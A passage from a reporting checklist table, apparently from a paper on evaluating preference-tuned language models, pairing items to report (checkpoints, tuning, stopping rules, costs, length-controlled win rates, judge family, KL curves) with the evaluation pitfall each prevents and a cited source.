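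| Starting model | Checkpoint for each method and reward model | Crediting the method with earlier training | New proposal |
| Tuning | Settings tried per method, rule for choosing among them, seeds kept for the final test | Rewarding a larger search | *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* |
| Stopping | Rule fixed in advance, final score, and peak score marked as needing true answers | Using knowledge that a developer would lack | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
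| Runs | Number of runs, standard deviation and 95% interval for each effect | Reporting noise as a gain | *What Broke & Why* |
| Costs | Answers, preference queries, judge calls, tokens and GPU-hours, each on its own line | Choosing a flattering unit | Nan and colleagues |
| Budgets | Results at three budgets, or the one budget to which the claim applies | Assuming that the ranking holds everywhere | New proposal |
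| Length | Raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and average length | Taking longer answers for better ones | Dubois and colleagues |
| Judge | Model family, and any link to the training data | Favouring the judge's own students | Li and colleagues |
| KL divergence | Curve of score against KL, with the stopping point marked | Comparing policies at arbitrary stages of training | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Tang and colleagues |
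| Verdicts | Acceptance rates for right and for wrong answers | Mistaking agreement for good judgment | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
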